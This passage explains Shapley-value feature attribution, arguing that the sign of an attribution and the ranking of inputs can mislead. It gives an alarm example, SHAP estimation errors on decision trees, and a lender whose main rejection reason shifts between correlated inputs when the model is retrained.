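A positive attribution implies that adding the input raises v for at least one coalition, but not necessarily for all of them. In the alarm example, each sensor has a negative attribution, yet its marginal contributions range from −1/2 to +1/8. The power switch's marginal contributions range from 0 to 1/4, so adding it never lowers v, whatever else is known. Reporting this range alongside the attribution would help readers judge how far to trust the sign. Neither the attribution nor the range indicates whether raising the input's value would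 raise the output.

A ranking orders the inputs by their average contribution to v for one model. Estimation errors may change this order. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact calculations for their six decision trees, the software gave the correct order for only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions. Retraining the model can also change the order. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. If income and debt-to-income ratio are highly correlated, either could come first, depending on the random seed used in training. The lender could retrain the model several times and name both reasons if their order keeps changing.
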